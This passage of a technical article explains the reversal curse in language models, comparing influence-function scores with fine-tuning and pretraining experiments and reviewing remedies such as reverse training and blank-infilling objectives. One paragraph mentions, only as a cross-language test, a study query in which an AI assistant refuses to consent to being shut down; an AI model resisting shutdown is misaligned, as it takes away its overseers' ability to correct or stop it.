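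Each contribution depends only on the token and the text before it. In the name-first sentence, the model predicts "Zorald Pfaff" before it has read anything about Astrobia. It then predicts "was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" with the name as context. Cutting off the sentence after the name removes the second set of contributions and leaves the first set unchanged, so

score of the name-first sentence − score of the name alone = total contribution of the description tokens.

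Only the description tokens could teach the model to connect this person with this office. Grosse and colleagues found that the difference was essentially zero. According to the scores, learning to predict the description from the name does not help the model predict the name from the description.

The name alone has some influence because the query measures the probability of an unfamiliar string. If we treat each word as one token, the log-probability of the completion is

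log P("Zorald" | prompt) + log P("Pfaff" | prompt, "Zorald").

Any text containing the name can teach a model that "Pfaff" follows "Zorald", which raises the second term. It may also make "Zorald" slightly more probable everywhere, which raises the first term. Neither change requires the model to know anything about Astrobia. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) interpret the result the same way in *The Reversal Curse*, where they say that the reversed examples seem to help only by making the answer's tokens more likely.

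In a description-first sentence, the model predicts the name from the description. The query measures the same prediction, so the name's tokens can contribute directly to the score.

### English and Mandarin

Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. Their prompt was a short English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion was its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential sequences had English text followed by a Mandarin translation. When the researchers swapped the order of the languages in these sequences, the scores fell by "at least an order of magnitude", and they say that some of the remaining influence might be random noise. The trend was consistent across model sizes.

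The paper includes one example for the 52-billion-parameter model, adapted from one of the most influential sequences. It consists of sentences about a singer's career, each next to its translation.

| Version of the text | Influence score | Predicted rise in the probability of the completion |
|---|---|---|
| Each English sentence before its Mandarin translation | 0.116 | 12.3% |
| Each Mandarin sentence before its English translation | 0.030 | 3.0% |
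| Mandarin sentences only | 0.020 | 2.0% |

In this example, reversing the order reduces the score by a factor of 3.9, to 0.030. The paper reports a larger, tenfold reduction for the set, and its abstract makes the still stronger claim that influences "decay to near-zero" when the order of key phrases is flipped.

"Near-zero" describes the influence score better after we subtract the score for the Mandarin text alone. The English-first version scores 0.096 more than the Mandarin-only version, while the Mandarin-first version scores only 0.010 more. Putting the Mandarin first therefore reduces what the English adds to the score by about 90%.

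This subtraction is less exact than the one for Zorald Pfaff, because removing the English sentences also changes the context in which the model predicts the later Mandarin ones. In the reversed text, every Mandarin sentence after the first still follows an English sentence, though not the one it translates. The model could learn to switch from English to Mandarin or to stay on the same topic, and this might account for the remaining 0.010.

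The choice of sequences may also exaggerate the drop. Grosse and colleagues started with texts that had some of the highest scores in their original order, so many kinds of edit would probably have lowered those scores. In the Astrobia test, they also reworded the text without changing the order, and the score could stay high. They do not describe a similar control for translation, so the invented facts are stronger evidence that order matters.

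The effect is surprising because influence in the larger models carries over well between languages. Anthropic tested this with the query in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The researchers translated it into Korean and Turkish, then scored the ten English sequences that had the most influence on the original. The influence of these sequences on the translated queries grew considerably with model size. Grosse reports that in the largest model it was as strong as their influence on the English query. An English text could therefore help a model answer in Turkish, but a text with Mandarin before English did little to help it translate English into Mandarin.

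### What the scores leave open

All these results were calculated on models that had already been trained. The invented sentences were not in the training data, and Grosse and colleagues did not train a model on them to see what it would learn. In his talk, Grosse says the paper reported the finding "just with influences". Sindlinger and colleagues criticise research on pretraining data more broadly, saying it had only assumed that influence functions work as intended.

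Grosse and colleagues similarly warn that their word-order experiments concern influence functions "rather than the full training procedure", and that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that the scores do not capture.

Reversal could also come from changes to the attention layers, which the scores leave out. Grosse and colleagues suggest that order matters because a model uses different layers to represent words it has read and words it is about to predict, but the scores do not test this directly.

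The scores are also limited to one stage of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that the effect of an example depends on when the model trains on it. A text that helps a model learn the concept "dog" early in training may later make it harder to tell a poodle from a terrier. A name-first sentence could have one effect early in pretraining and another at the end, but Grosse and colleagues computed their scores only at the end.

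Berglund and colleagues add that all the results come from private models, although they find the justification for the method's approximations convincing.

### A prediction that training could refute

Berglund and colleagues predict from this result that a model will not generalise to both directions unless it has been pretrained on facts in both. To test this, we need to separate learning the fact from becoming familiar with the name.

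Let A be an invented name and B an invented description that applies only to A. "A is B" stands for any sentence with the name first, and "B is A" for any sentence with the description first. Start with the same model each time, train it on a text S, and define

g(S) = log P(A | B) after training − log P(A | B) before training.

Here P(A | B) is the probability that the model completes a prompt containing the description with the name. The influence scores imply two predictions:

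- g("A is B") ≈ g("A"), so a name-first sentence helps no more than the name alone.
- g("B is A") is much larger than g("A"), so a description-first sentence teaches the model the association.

Suppose log P(A | B) starts at −20 nats. Training on "B is A" raises it to −2, while training on either "A is B" or the name alone raises it to −14. Training on "A is B" makes the right answer about 400 times more likely, but the prediction holds because training on the name alone has the same effect. If "A is B" had raised the log-probability to −11 instead, the extra 3 nats would be evidence that the model had learned something about the fact in reverse.

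We can express the amount of reversal as a fraction of what the model learns in the direct order:

r = [g("A is B") − g("A")] / [g("B is A") − g("A")].

In the example, r is 0 when the log-probability reaches −14 and 0.25 when it reaches −11. If the model learns the fact equally well from both orders, r is 1. The ratio is useful only if the model clearly learns from "B is A", because otherwise the training was too weak to test anything.

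The same calculation with the three translation scores gives a ratio of about 0.10. The difference between a small effect and no effect matters when a model sees a fact many times. If the effects added up, a hundred copies of the Mandarin-first text would add 1 nat beyond the effect of the Mandarin alone, compared with 9.6 nats for the English-first text. A ratio of exactly zero would imply no reversal, however many copies the model saw. The Astrobia result supports a value close to zero, but a linear estimate becomes less reliable as training moves the model further from its starting point.

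A value of r clearly above zero would refute the prediction for the model and training method tested. It would not show the cause, which could be an error in the approximations or the kind of nonlinear learning that Grosse and colleagues warn about. A value near zero would support the prediction about order but would not show that the scores have the right size in nats. It also would not show that the curvature correction is necessary, because a gradient dot product might give the same answer.

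The prediction is about what a model learns through changes to its parameters. If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model may be able to reverse it without having learned anything new in training. A model may also answer questions about George Washington in both directions because its training data contained both orders. A fair test therefore needs new facts, training sentences in only one order, and prompts that do not contain the answer.

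Berglund and colleagues ran a closely related test by fine-tuning models on invented facts. For comparison, they used a random name from the training data instead of training on the name alone. When they prompted the models with a description, they detected no difference between the log-probabilities of the correct name and the random one.

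## The fine-tuning test of "A is B" and "B is A"

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts stated in one order, then asked about them in the other. The models answered almost none of the reversed questions, a failure the researchers named the reversal curse. Influence scores had implied the same result, so some commentators count it as a successful prediction. How much the result supports influence functions depends on how closely the experiment matches the influence calculation.

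### Thirty facts in each order

The researchers used GPT-4 to invent pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They randomly divided the pairs into three groups of 30. In one group, the training sentences always put the name first, and in another they always put the description first. In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers used this third group only for training, to give the models a chance to learn that people state facts in either order.

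Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used for it, for a total of 3,600 short documents. No document mentioned more than one of the invented people. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, three times each with different random seeds. They chose the settings in trial runs that went through the data ten times, so each one-order fact appeared 300 times in a run. The loss covered every token, as in the influence scores, so the models were also trained to predict the names that opened the name-first sentences.

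To test the models, the researchers wrote ten new prompts for each fact. The table shows how often the largest model gave exactly the right answer, averaged over its three runs.

| Order in training | Asked for the name, given the description | Asked for the description, given the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The middle column corresponds to the Astrobia query. Both of its figures come from the same kind of question, and only the order of the training sentences differs. The right-hand column tests the opposite reversal. The model scored lower there even in the trained order, partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

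### Attempts to make the models generalise

To check whether the failure depended on the training settings, Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7b, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero with every combination.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of Llama-7b, including the attention layers that the influence scores leave out, and the model still did not learn the reverse direction.

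More data did not help either. One run trained the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact. The model named 99.9% of the people whose descriptions came first in the training sentences and none of those whose names came first.

They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains only a short series of input vectors placed before the text. They trained Llama-7b this way on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington, with ten random seeds. It learned to predict the description from her name, but it predicted her name about as well from someone else's description as from her own. Influence functions estimate the effect of changes to a model's parameters, so they don't apply to prompt tuning, and the failure is therefore broader than the influence scores suggested.

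The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 the statement and three worked examples, then asked for the reverse. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of them. The models could therefore answer this kind of question, but in the main experiment they could not retrieve the fact from their parameters in the reverse direction.

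Another experiment replaced the descriptions of people with instructions. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs and turned each into an instruction. One dataset put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed directly by its answer, to show the models how to follow the instructions. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs.

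A thousand demonstrations did not teach Llama-1 models to use an instruction in reverse. Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly after question-first instructions, but fewer than 7% after answer-first instructions. Berglund and colleagues attribute these few correct answers to chance, because a model can sometimes guess an answer that suits the question.

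### What the log-probabilities can rule out

Accuracy can miss partial learning, because the right name can become much more likely without becoming the model's answer. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. The models had seen both names in training, so the difference is a proxy for g("A is B") − g("A"), the gain beyond familiarity with the name. The influence scores imply that this gain is close to zero.

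The researchers averaged each log-probability over the ten prompts for a fact, which gave 30 pairs per run. They applied a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with the variation between pairs. The first four columns of numbers below come from their results or follow by subtraction, and the last two can be calculated from the p-values.

| Model size | Correct name | Random name | Difference | p-value | Standard error | Upper end of 95% interval |
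|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69 | −10.54 | −0.15 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 350M | −10.71 | −10.28 | −0.43 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 350M | −11.12 | −10.15 | −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.3B | −10.31 | −9.32 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.3B | −9.93 | −9.65 | −0.28 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | −11.43 | −10.98 | −0.45 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6.7B | −10.41 | −9.61 | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
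| 6.7B | −10.56 | −10.00 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6.7B | −10.20 | −9.26 | −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 175B | −10.47 | −10.28 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 175B | −19.49 | −18.79 | −0.70 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 175B | −10.87 | −11.15 | +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the true difference were zero. It depends on the ratio of the difference to its standard error, which is the typical error in the estimate. With 30 pairs, a p-value of 0.11 corresponds to a ratio of 1.65. In the first run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.99 nats, so the standard error was 0.99/1.65 = 0.60 nats. The same calculation gives standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 nats for eleven of the runs and 1.6 nats for the other.

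None of the twelve differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. A second test, which compares the whole distributions of log-probabilities, also found no significant difference in any run. But a difference had to reach about 2.05 standard errors to be significant, which is 1.0 to 1.6 nats in most runs. If the correct name had gained 1 nat, the test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it in a run with a standard error of 0.6.

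The observed differences give tighter limits, because nearly all of them are negative. For the three smaller model sizes, the 95% intervals exclude gains above 0.9 nats. The evidence against a small gain is weakest for the 175-billion-parameter model, where the three upper limits are 1.4, 2.5 and 1.4 nats. Gains of that size would make the correct name 4 to 12 times more likely.

We can compare these limits with what the models learned in the trained order. Berglund and colleagues do not give log-probabilities for the trained order, but a model that names the right person 96.7% of the time probably assigns the name a log-probability not far below zero. A random name gets about −10 in most runs, so learning the fact directly probably adds close to 10 nats. A missed gain of 1 nat would then be about a tenth of the direct effect, roughly the ratio in the Mandarin translation example, where the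 influence scores were consistent with a small effect in reverse. The fine-tuning test rules out anything close to full reversal, but one run could easily miss an effect a tenth as large as the direct one.

The correct name was less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs. If the runs were independent and either name was equally likely to come out ahead, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.6% of the time. But all the runs used the same 30 facts. If the correct names contained rarer words than the random ones, for example, that could make them less likely in every run. The table therefore does not show that training on a fact makes the right name less likely.

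The choice of random names could also have biased the comparison. Berglund and colleagues drew them from the fine-tuning data, in which 60 of the 90 people appear in description-first sentences. If some of the random names belonged to those people, fine-tuning had trained the models to produce them after a description. This would raise the probability of the random names and could hide a small gain for the correct ones.

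More runs with the same facts would reduce seed noise but not the error from testing only 30 facts. If the differences vary as much between facts as they did here, we would need about 270 facts to cut the standard error from 0.6 to 0.2 nats.

Seed noise can still be large. One of the 175-billion-parameter runs gave the correct names an average log-probability of −19.49, about 9 nats lower than in the other two runs. Comparing correct names across runs would have hidden any plausible effect. Comparing correct and random names within the same run removes most of this noise, because the random names in that run were also about 8 nats less likely.

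### Training from scratch

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, but most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested reversal in models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, followed by their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

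The researchers split the people into two halves. They trained the models on everyone's biography, and also on reversed questions, with answers, about the people in one half. These questions gave some or all of a person's details and asked for the name. The researchers then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half. The models had therefore trained on many examples of the reversed task, and only had to apply it to other people whose biographies were in the training data.

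Their accuracy was close to zero, even on the easiest question, which gave all six details and asked only for the first name. It made no difference whether the models trained on the questions after the biographies or alongside them. Allen-Zhu and Li got nearly the same result with up to 5 million people, with models about 5.5 times larger, and with three model designs.

The models had learned the facts. Models trained on five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in random order, and then fine-tuned on ordinary questions could give a person's details from the name with an average accuracy above 96%. Accuracy on the reversed questions improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name.

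To help with the reversed questions, a training text has to give the details before the name first appears. In some of the datasets, every sentence began with the person's full name, so from the second sentence onwards the name came after some of the details. This did not help. The name had already appeared in the biography, so a model could predict it by copying, without connecting it to the details.

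These experiments are closer than fine-tuning to the pretraining that influence scores are meant to describe, although the models were small and trained only on artificial text. Allen-Zhu and Li report accuracy but not log-probabilities, so their results cannot exclude a small increase in the probability of the right name. The GPT-3 test partly avoids this weakness.

### Evidence from real facts

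Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It named 79% of the parents, including Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise. They then gave it each parent it had named and asked for a child. It named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they asked about each parent ten times and counted one correct answer as a success.

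The two percentages have different denominators. GPT-4 named 79% of about 2,000 parents, while the 33% is a share of only the 1,573 parent–child pairs for which it had named the parent. On those pairs, it scored 100% in the first direction and 33% in the other. This comparison favours the first direction because the researchers left out every pair for which GPT-4 could not name the parent.

The gap may have other explanations. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could make it reluctant to answer questions about a celebrity's mother. Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A difference in the amount of text in each direction is harder to rule out. Articles about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, but few texts start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and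 then name her son. Berglund and colleagues think that this imbalance and the reversal curse together explain the gap, but they did not know what was in the training data and call their conclusions tentative.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger gap with sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%. The advantage of using the novel is that its sentences nearly always appear in the same order. However, the researchers present the result only as an illustration, because they could not control GPT-4's training data either.

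### The measured effect of a single sentence

An influence score estimates the effect of one extra copy of one text, which is a far smaller change than 300 presentations of a fact. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured effects on this smaller scale in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They trained Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, for one step on a single sentence and recorded how the loss on other sentences changed. They then restored the original model and repeated the procedure with the next sentence.

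The sentences used invented words, such as "klarbu" and "pimjon", in place of A and B. One set described group membership, for example "A belongs to the set of B". If the model learned the relation, a training step on this sentence should make "B is a set that contains A" more likely, because both state the same fact. It should raise the likelihood of "B belongs to the set of A" less, because that sentence reverses the meaning. Averaged over ten repeats with different words, the training step did not lead the model to favour the true statement over the false one.

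This fits the Astrobia scores, in which the name-first sentence had some influence, but only through the name. Matelsky and colleagues call this remaining influence paradoxical because it means a sentence can raise the probability of its own reversal. It is not paradoxical if the increase comes from familiarity with the words, which would raise the probability of true and false statements alike.

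For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in loss is approximately

change in loss on p ≈ −η ∇L(t)ᵀ ∇L(p),

where t is the training sentence, p is the test sentence and η is the learning rate. This is a gradient dot product, so the experiment is closer to a measurement of the simplest influence score than of the curvature-corrected one. The formula also gives the same result when t and p change places. This symmetry might seem to rule out the reversal curse, but it does not. It means that "A is B" helps the whole sentence "B is A" as much as "B is A" helps "A is B". Both effects could be close to zero, or could come entirely from the shared words.

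The measurements are too rough to test whether an influence score is the right size. Matelsky and colleagues report that their results varied greatly with the invented words they used. They also measured the loss on the whole test sentence, whereas an influence score for a completion leaves out the prompt. They did not calculate influence scores for Phi-3, so there are no predicted values to compare with the measurements.

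### Did influence functions predict the reversal curse?

Grosse and colleagues published their scores in August 2023, and Berglund and colleagues posted their fine-tuning results on 21 September. But Berglund's team had started work before the scores came out. Two of its members, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the failure during a previous project, and the team downloaded its list of celebrities on 28 June. Allen-Zhu and Li presented their work internally at Meta on 19 July and made it public on 25 September.

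The groups were also in contact. Grosse and colleagues thank Owain Evans, who managed the reversal-curse project, for comments on their manuscript, and Berglund and colleagues thank Grosse for comments on theirs. The two groups reached the same finding at about the same time by different methods. Grosse and colleagues say they noticed the effect of word order while studying the most influential sequences, whereas Berglund and colleagues ran fine-tuning experiments. The influence scores were therefore not a forecast that other researchers later set out to test. They were a "prediction" only in the sense that they implied a result that training could have contradicted.

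Berglund and colleagues say that their main experiment confirms a "closely related prediction". The table shows how the two tests differ.

| | Influence scores | Fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own models, up to 52 billion parameters | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, and Llama-1 |
| Stage of training | End of pretraining | Fine-tuning after pretraining |
| Amount of training on each fact | One extra copy of one sentence | 30 paraphrases, repeated over several passes |
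| Comparison for familiarity with the name | The name without the description | A random name from the same data |
| Result for name-first sentences | Essentially no effect beyond the name | No detectable effect beyond the name |

Some of these differences make the agreement more impressive. Fine-tuning raised some answers from very unlikely to nearly certain, a change large enough that the nonlinear learning Grosse and colleagues had warned about could have occurred. The models still did not reverse the facts. The conclusion from the scores therefore held well outside the range in which the method is supposed to be accurate, so the accuracy of the scores cannot explain why it held.

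The result was also a useful test because it was surprising. Most people would expect a model that has learned who directed a film to name the director when given the film. A text search with BM25 would score "A is B" and "B is A" the same if they contained the same words. Influence functions distinguished the two, and training confirmed the difference.

But the test does not show that the more elaborate parts of the method (the Hessian, the PBRF and EK-FAC) are necessary. We could make the same prediction just by knowing that these models learn to predict each word from the words before it. A name-first sentence trains a model to predict the description from the name, but the question requires it to predict the name from the description. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Berglund and colleagues report whether a gradient dot product would have given the same prediction.

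The test also cannot check the size of the scores, because Berglund and colleagues had no influence scores for the sentences about Daphne Barrington or for the models they fine-tuned. They confirmed a difference between two kinds of sentence. Researchers mostly use influence functions to find the few texts in a large training set that matter most for a query, and a method could be right about word order but still choose the wrong texts.

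## Why direction matters, and which kinds of training remove the effect

Training a model on "A is B" teaches it to produce B after A, but this learning does not carry over to the reverse question, even though the same network handles both directions. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested them by changing the training data, the training objective and the network itself.

### Why the reverse answer stays unlearned

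The simplest explanation comes from the training loss. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, note that when A always comes before B, next-token training raises the probability of B given A but does not necessarily raise the probability of A given B. Berglund and colleagues similarly say that the gradient update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A.

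This explains why training does not reward the reverse answer, but not why the reverse answer doesn't improve as a side effect. Grosse and colleagues suggest this is because a model's lower layers begin processing the words it has read, while its upper layers work out the details of the words it is about to predict. In "George Washington was the first President of the United States", the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers predict the description. For the reverse query, the lower layers must represent the description and the upper layers must predict the name. Different layers have separate weights, so changing how the lower layers represent George Washington does not directly change how the upper layers produce his name.

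Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed the effect mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, the parameters form a table Θ with one row for each token the model can read and one column for each token it can predict. The entry Θ(x, y) determines how strongly the model predicts y after x. For a training text in which B follows A, the gradient of the log-probability is

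∂ log P(B | A) / ∂Θ(A, v) = (1 if v is B, otherwise 0) − P(v | A),

and it is zero in every row except A's. Training on the text therefore changes only row A, while the reverse question depends only on row B.

When we apply the influence formula to this table, the training gradient lies in row A and the query gradient in row B, so their dot product is zero. The curvature correction doesn't mix the rows, because each prediction depends on only one row. The influence score is therefore exactly zero, which is correct for training of any length because the same argument applies at every step.

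Zhu and colleagues extended the result to tokens represented by random vectors, which overlap slightly. They proved that

reversal loss now / reversal loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε,

where ε can be very small if the vectors are long enough. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the reversal loss is still at least 93% of its starting value. This holds even when the training data contains other pairs in both orders.

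Their proof for a one-layer transformer assumes single-token entities, three-token sentences and weights that start at zero. It also assumes that the last token of the prompt, which names the relation, does not attend to itself. As a result, the model's answer does not depend on the relation, so the model could not have learned a rule about inverse relations. Their experiment with a 24-layer transformer is more informative. They trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten random seeds, it predicted the missing direction no better than a uniform guess.

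### Connecting the two representations of an entity

If separate representations cause the failure, connecting them should reduce it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this with invented facts about two groups of entities. The training data gave facts about the first group in both directions, so that the model could learn how the two directions relate, and facts about the second group in one direction only.

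When Wang and Sun gave each entity its own learnable vector instead of a name, ordinary transformers learned to reverse the facts about the second group. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Wang and Sun reported the best test result from any point in a run of three million steps. When they gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

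Wang and Sun then changed the training objective so that the model had to predict the lower layers' representation of the answer instead of its name. This links the two representations that Grosse and colleagues describe as separate, and the models could then reverse facts stated with names. The models did worse when the network was deeper or when more entities shared a first or last name. Wang and Sun attribute this to interference, since an update about one person also changes the representations of people with similar names. Memory layers that keep entities separate improved the results, but adding those layers to a standard transformer did not help.

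The experiments support the layer-based explanation, although the redesign required knowing in advance where the network represents each entity. They conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result, in which a 24-layer model failed with single-token entities. Wang and Sun used thousands of entities instead of a few hundred and trained for much longer, which may account for the difference, but neither study tested this.

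### Adding text in the reverse order

A more direct remedy is to put the missing direction into the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text together with a reversed copy. One method reverses the order of the words but keeps names intact, so the reversed version of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". Another cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order.

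The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on invented people like those in the GPT-3 experiment.

| Fine-tuning data | Name-first facts, asked for the name | Description-first facts, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies that keep names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies made of segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

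The method has to keep the whole answer in its normal order. If it keeps only names intact, it still scrambles the descriptions, so the model is never trained to produce a correctly ordered description after a name.

Golovneva and colleagues also tried reversal during pretraining. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal order, which took the same amount of compute. Reversal helped with rare facts. With ten attempts per question, the model trained in both directions identified a celebrity from a parent's name 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the other. But it did slightly worse overall, averaging 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4%.

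In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a language model write the extra training text. Their prompt asked for rephrasings of each statement and inferences from it, and its examples included reversals. They added the results to the fine-tuning data for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities from near zero to near the maximum.

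In this test, the model chose between the right name and three others. Before fine-tuning it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score below that, because the model then always preferred names that had been the answer to a description during training. This makes it more likely that Berglund and colleagues' choice of random names biased their log-probability test.

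### Objectives that use the text on both sides

Other methods keep the facts in their original order but change what the model has to predict. Lv and colleagues studied GLM, a family of models that can learn by blank infilling, in which the model reconstructs a hidden span of text from the words on both sides. They fine-tuned two GLM models on the name-first facts, once with blank infilling and once with ordinary next-token prediction.

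With blank infilling, the 2-billion-parameter model named the right person 88% of the time and the 10-billion-parameter model 74%. With next-token prediction, both scored 0%, as did two Llama models. Network design and pretraining data can't explain the difference, because the same models were tested under both objectives. Lv and colleagues adapted the Llama models to an objective similar to blank infilling, which raised their accuracy to about 70%. For description-first facts, the adapted objective made the right description more likely but hardly changed how often the model produced it exactly.

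Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of such objectives matters. They tested BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and Gemma-3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that reads from left to right. For one dataset, they trained smaller models from scratch. The training data included many facts in both orders and the test facts in one order only.

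To train a left-to-right model, they showed it a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and computed the loss only on the complete one. If the hidden word is A, the model is still predicting the next token, but it has to predict A when B is already in the context.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A. The table compares the two versions on reversed questions.

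| Test facts | Two-way reading, A sometimes hidden | Left-to-right reading, A sometimes hidden | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic relations, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

When A is never hidden, the left-to-right model can copy it from the first version of the sentence, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies that repeated the name. The model has to predict A from B, and seeing A after B is not enough.

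Ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on these tests. This result dates from April 2026, so the reversal curse still occurs in models newer than the GPT-3 and Llama-1 models in which Berglund and colleagues found it. But Gemma-3 4B is small by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments described here do not cover the largest current models.

### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity just before they answered forward and reverse questions about 20 facts. If a model had stored each fact once, the forward and reverse patterns of activity for a fact should be closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts. The forward and reverse patterns were far apart in both kinds of model.

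The patterns for a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be consistently related, for example by a fixed shift. To test this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the difference between two patterns to tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the two-way model, it mostly failed to distinguish reversals from pairs of facts about the same entity.

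Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two entries. The evidence is indirect, because a linear classifier cannot detect a nonlinear relationship, and the two kinds of model differ in size and pretraining as well as objective. Two entries would fit the influence calculation well, because predicting B from A and predicting A from B would then be separate things to learn, each with its own gradient.

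### When models appear to reverse a fact

In some tests, a model can answer reversed questions correctly without having learned to reverse the facts. The clearest case is when the facts appear in the prompt. GPT-3 could reverse facts given this way, and when Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into Gemini's prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, Gemini answered nearly all of the reversed questions correctly.

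Multiple-choice questions can also hide the failure. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on the same invented people, then asked for names using open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B. Scores on the open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

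| Order in training | Open question: who fits this description? | Same question with four names to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

After name-first training, the model could choose the right name from a list but could not produce it unaided. Lin and colleagues explain this by how models recall facts. When they asked four models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models started from a name in 70% to 100% of cases. A model that has learned "A is B" can recall the description of each listed name and pick the one that matches, which uses the fact only in its original direction.

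The same habit explains the poor multiple-choice score after description-first training. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it started from the name Xavier Pendleton, wrote that he had composed the work, and chose him. Lin and colleagues tried several ways to train this habit away, with little success.

A model that reasons before answering could do the same without a list, by thinking of possible names and checking each one. Its success would be weak evidence that training had connected B to A in its parameters. To test an influence score, we need to measure the probability of A immediately after a prompt that contains only B.

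A model can also answer a reversed question by using other facts in its training data. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. The model did better than chance on reversed questions even when no reversed statements were added to the training data. They suggest that it may have inferred the answers from related facts. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might conclude that eagles are birds from the statement that eagles have wings. An influence score near zero for "birds include eagles" could therefore be correct even though the model answers the reversed question.

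Finally, some reversals are not valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is a fair test only if the relation also changes to its inverse. "Femp are more dangerous than glon" does not imply "glon are more dangerous than femp", so a model that becomes more confident in the second statement has made an error.

### Identity statements

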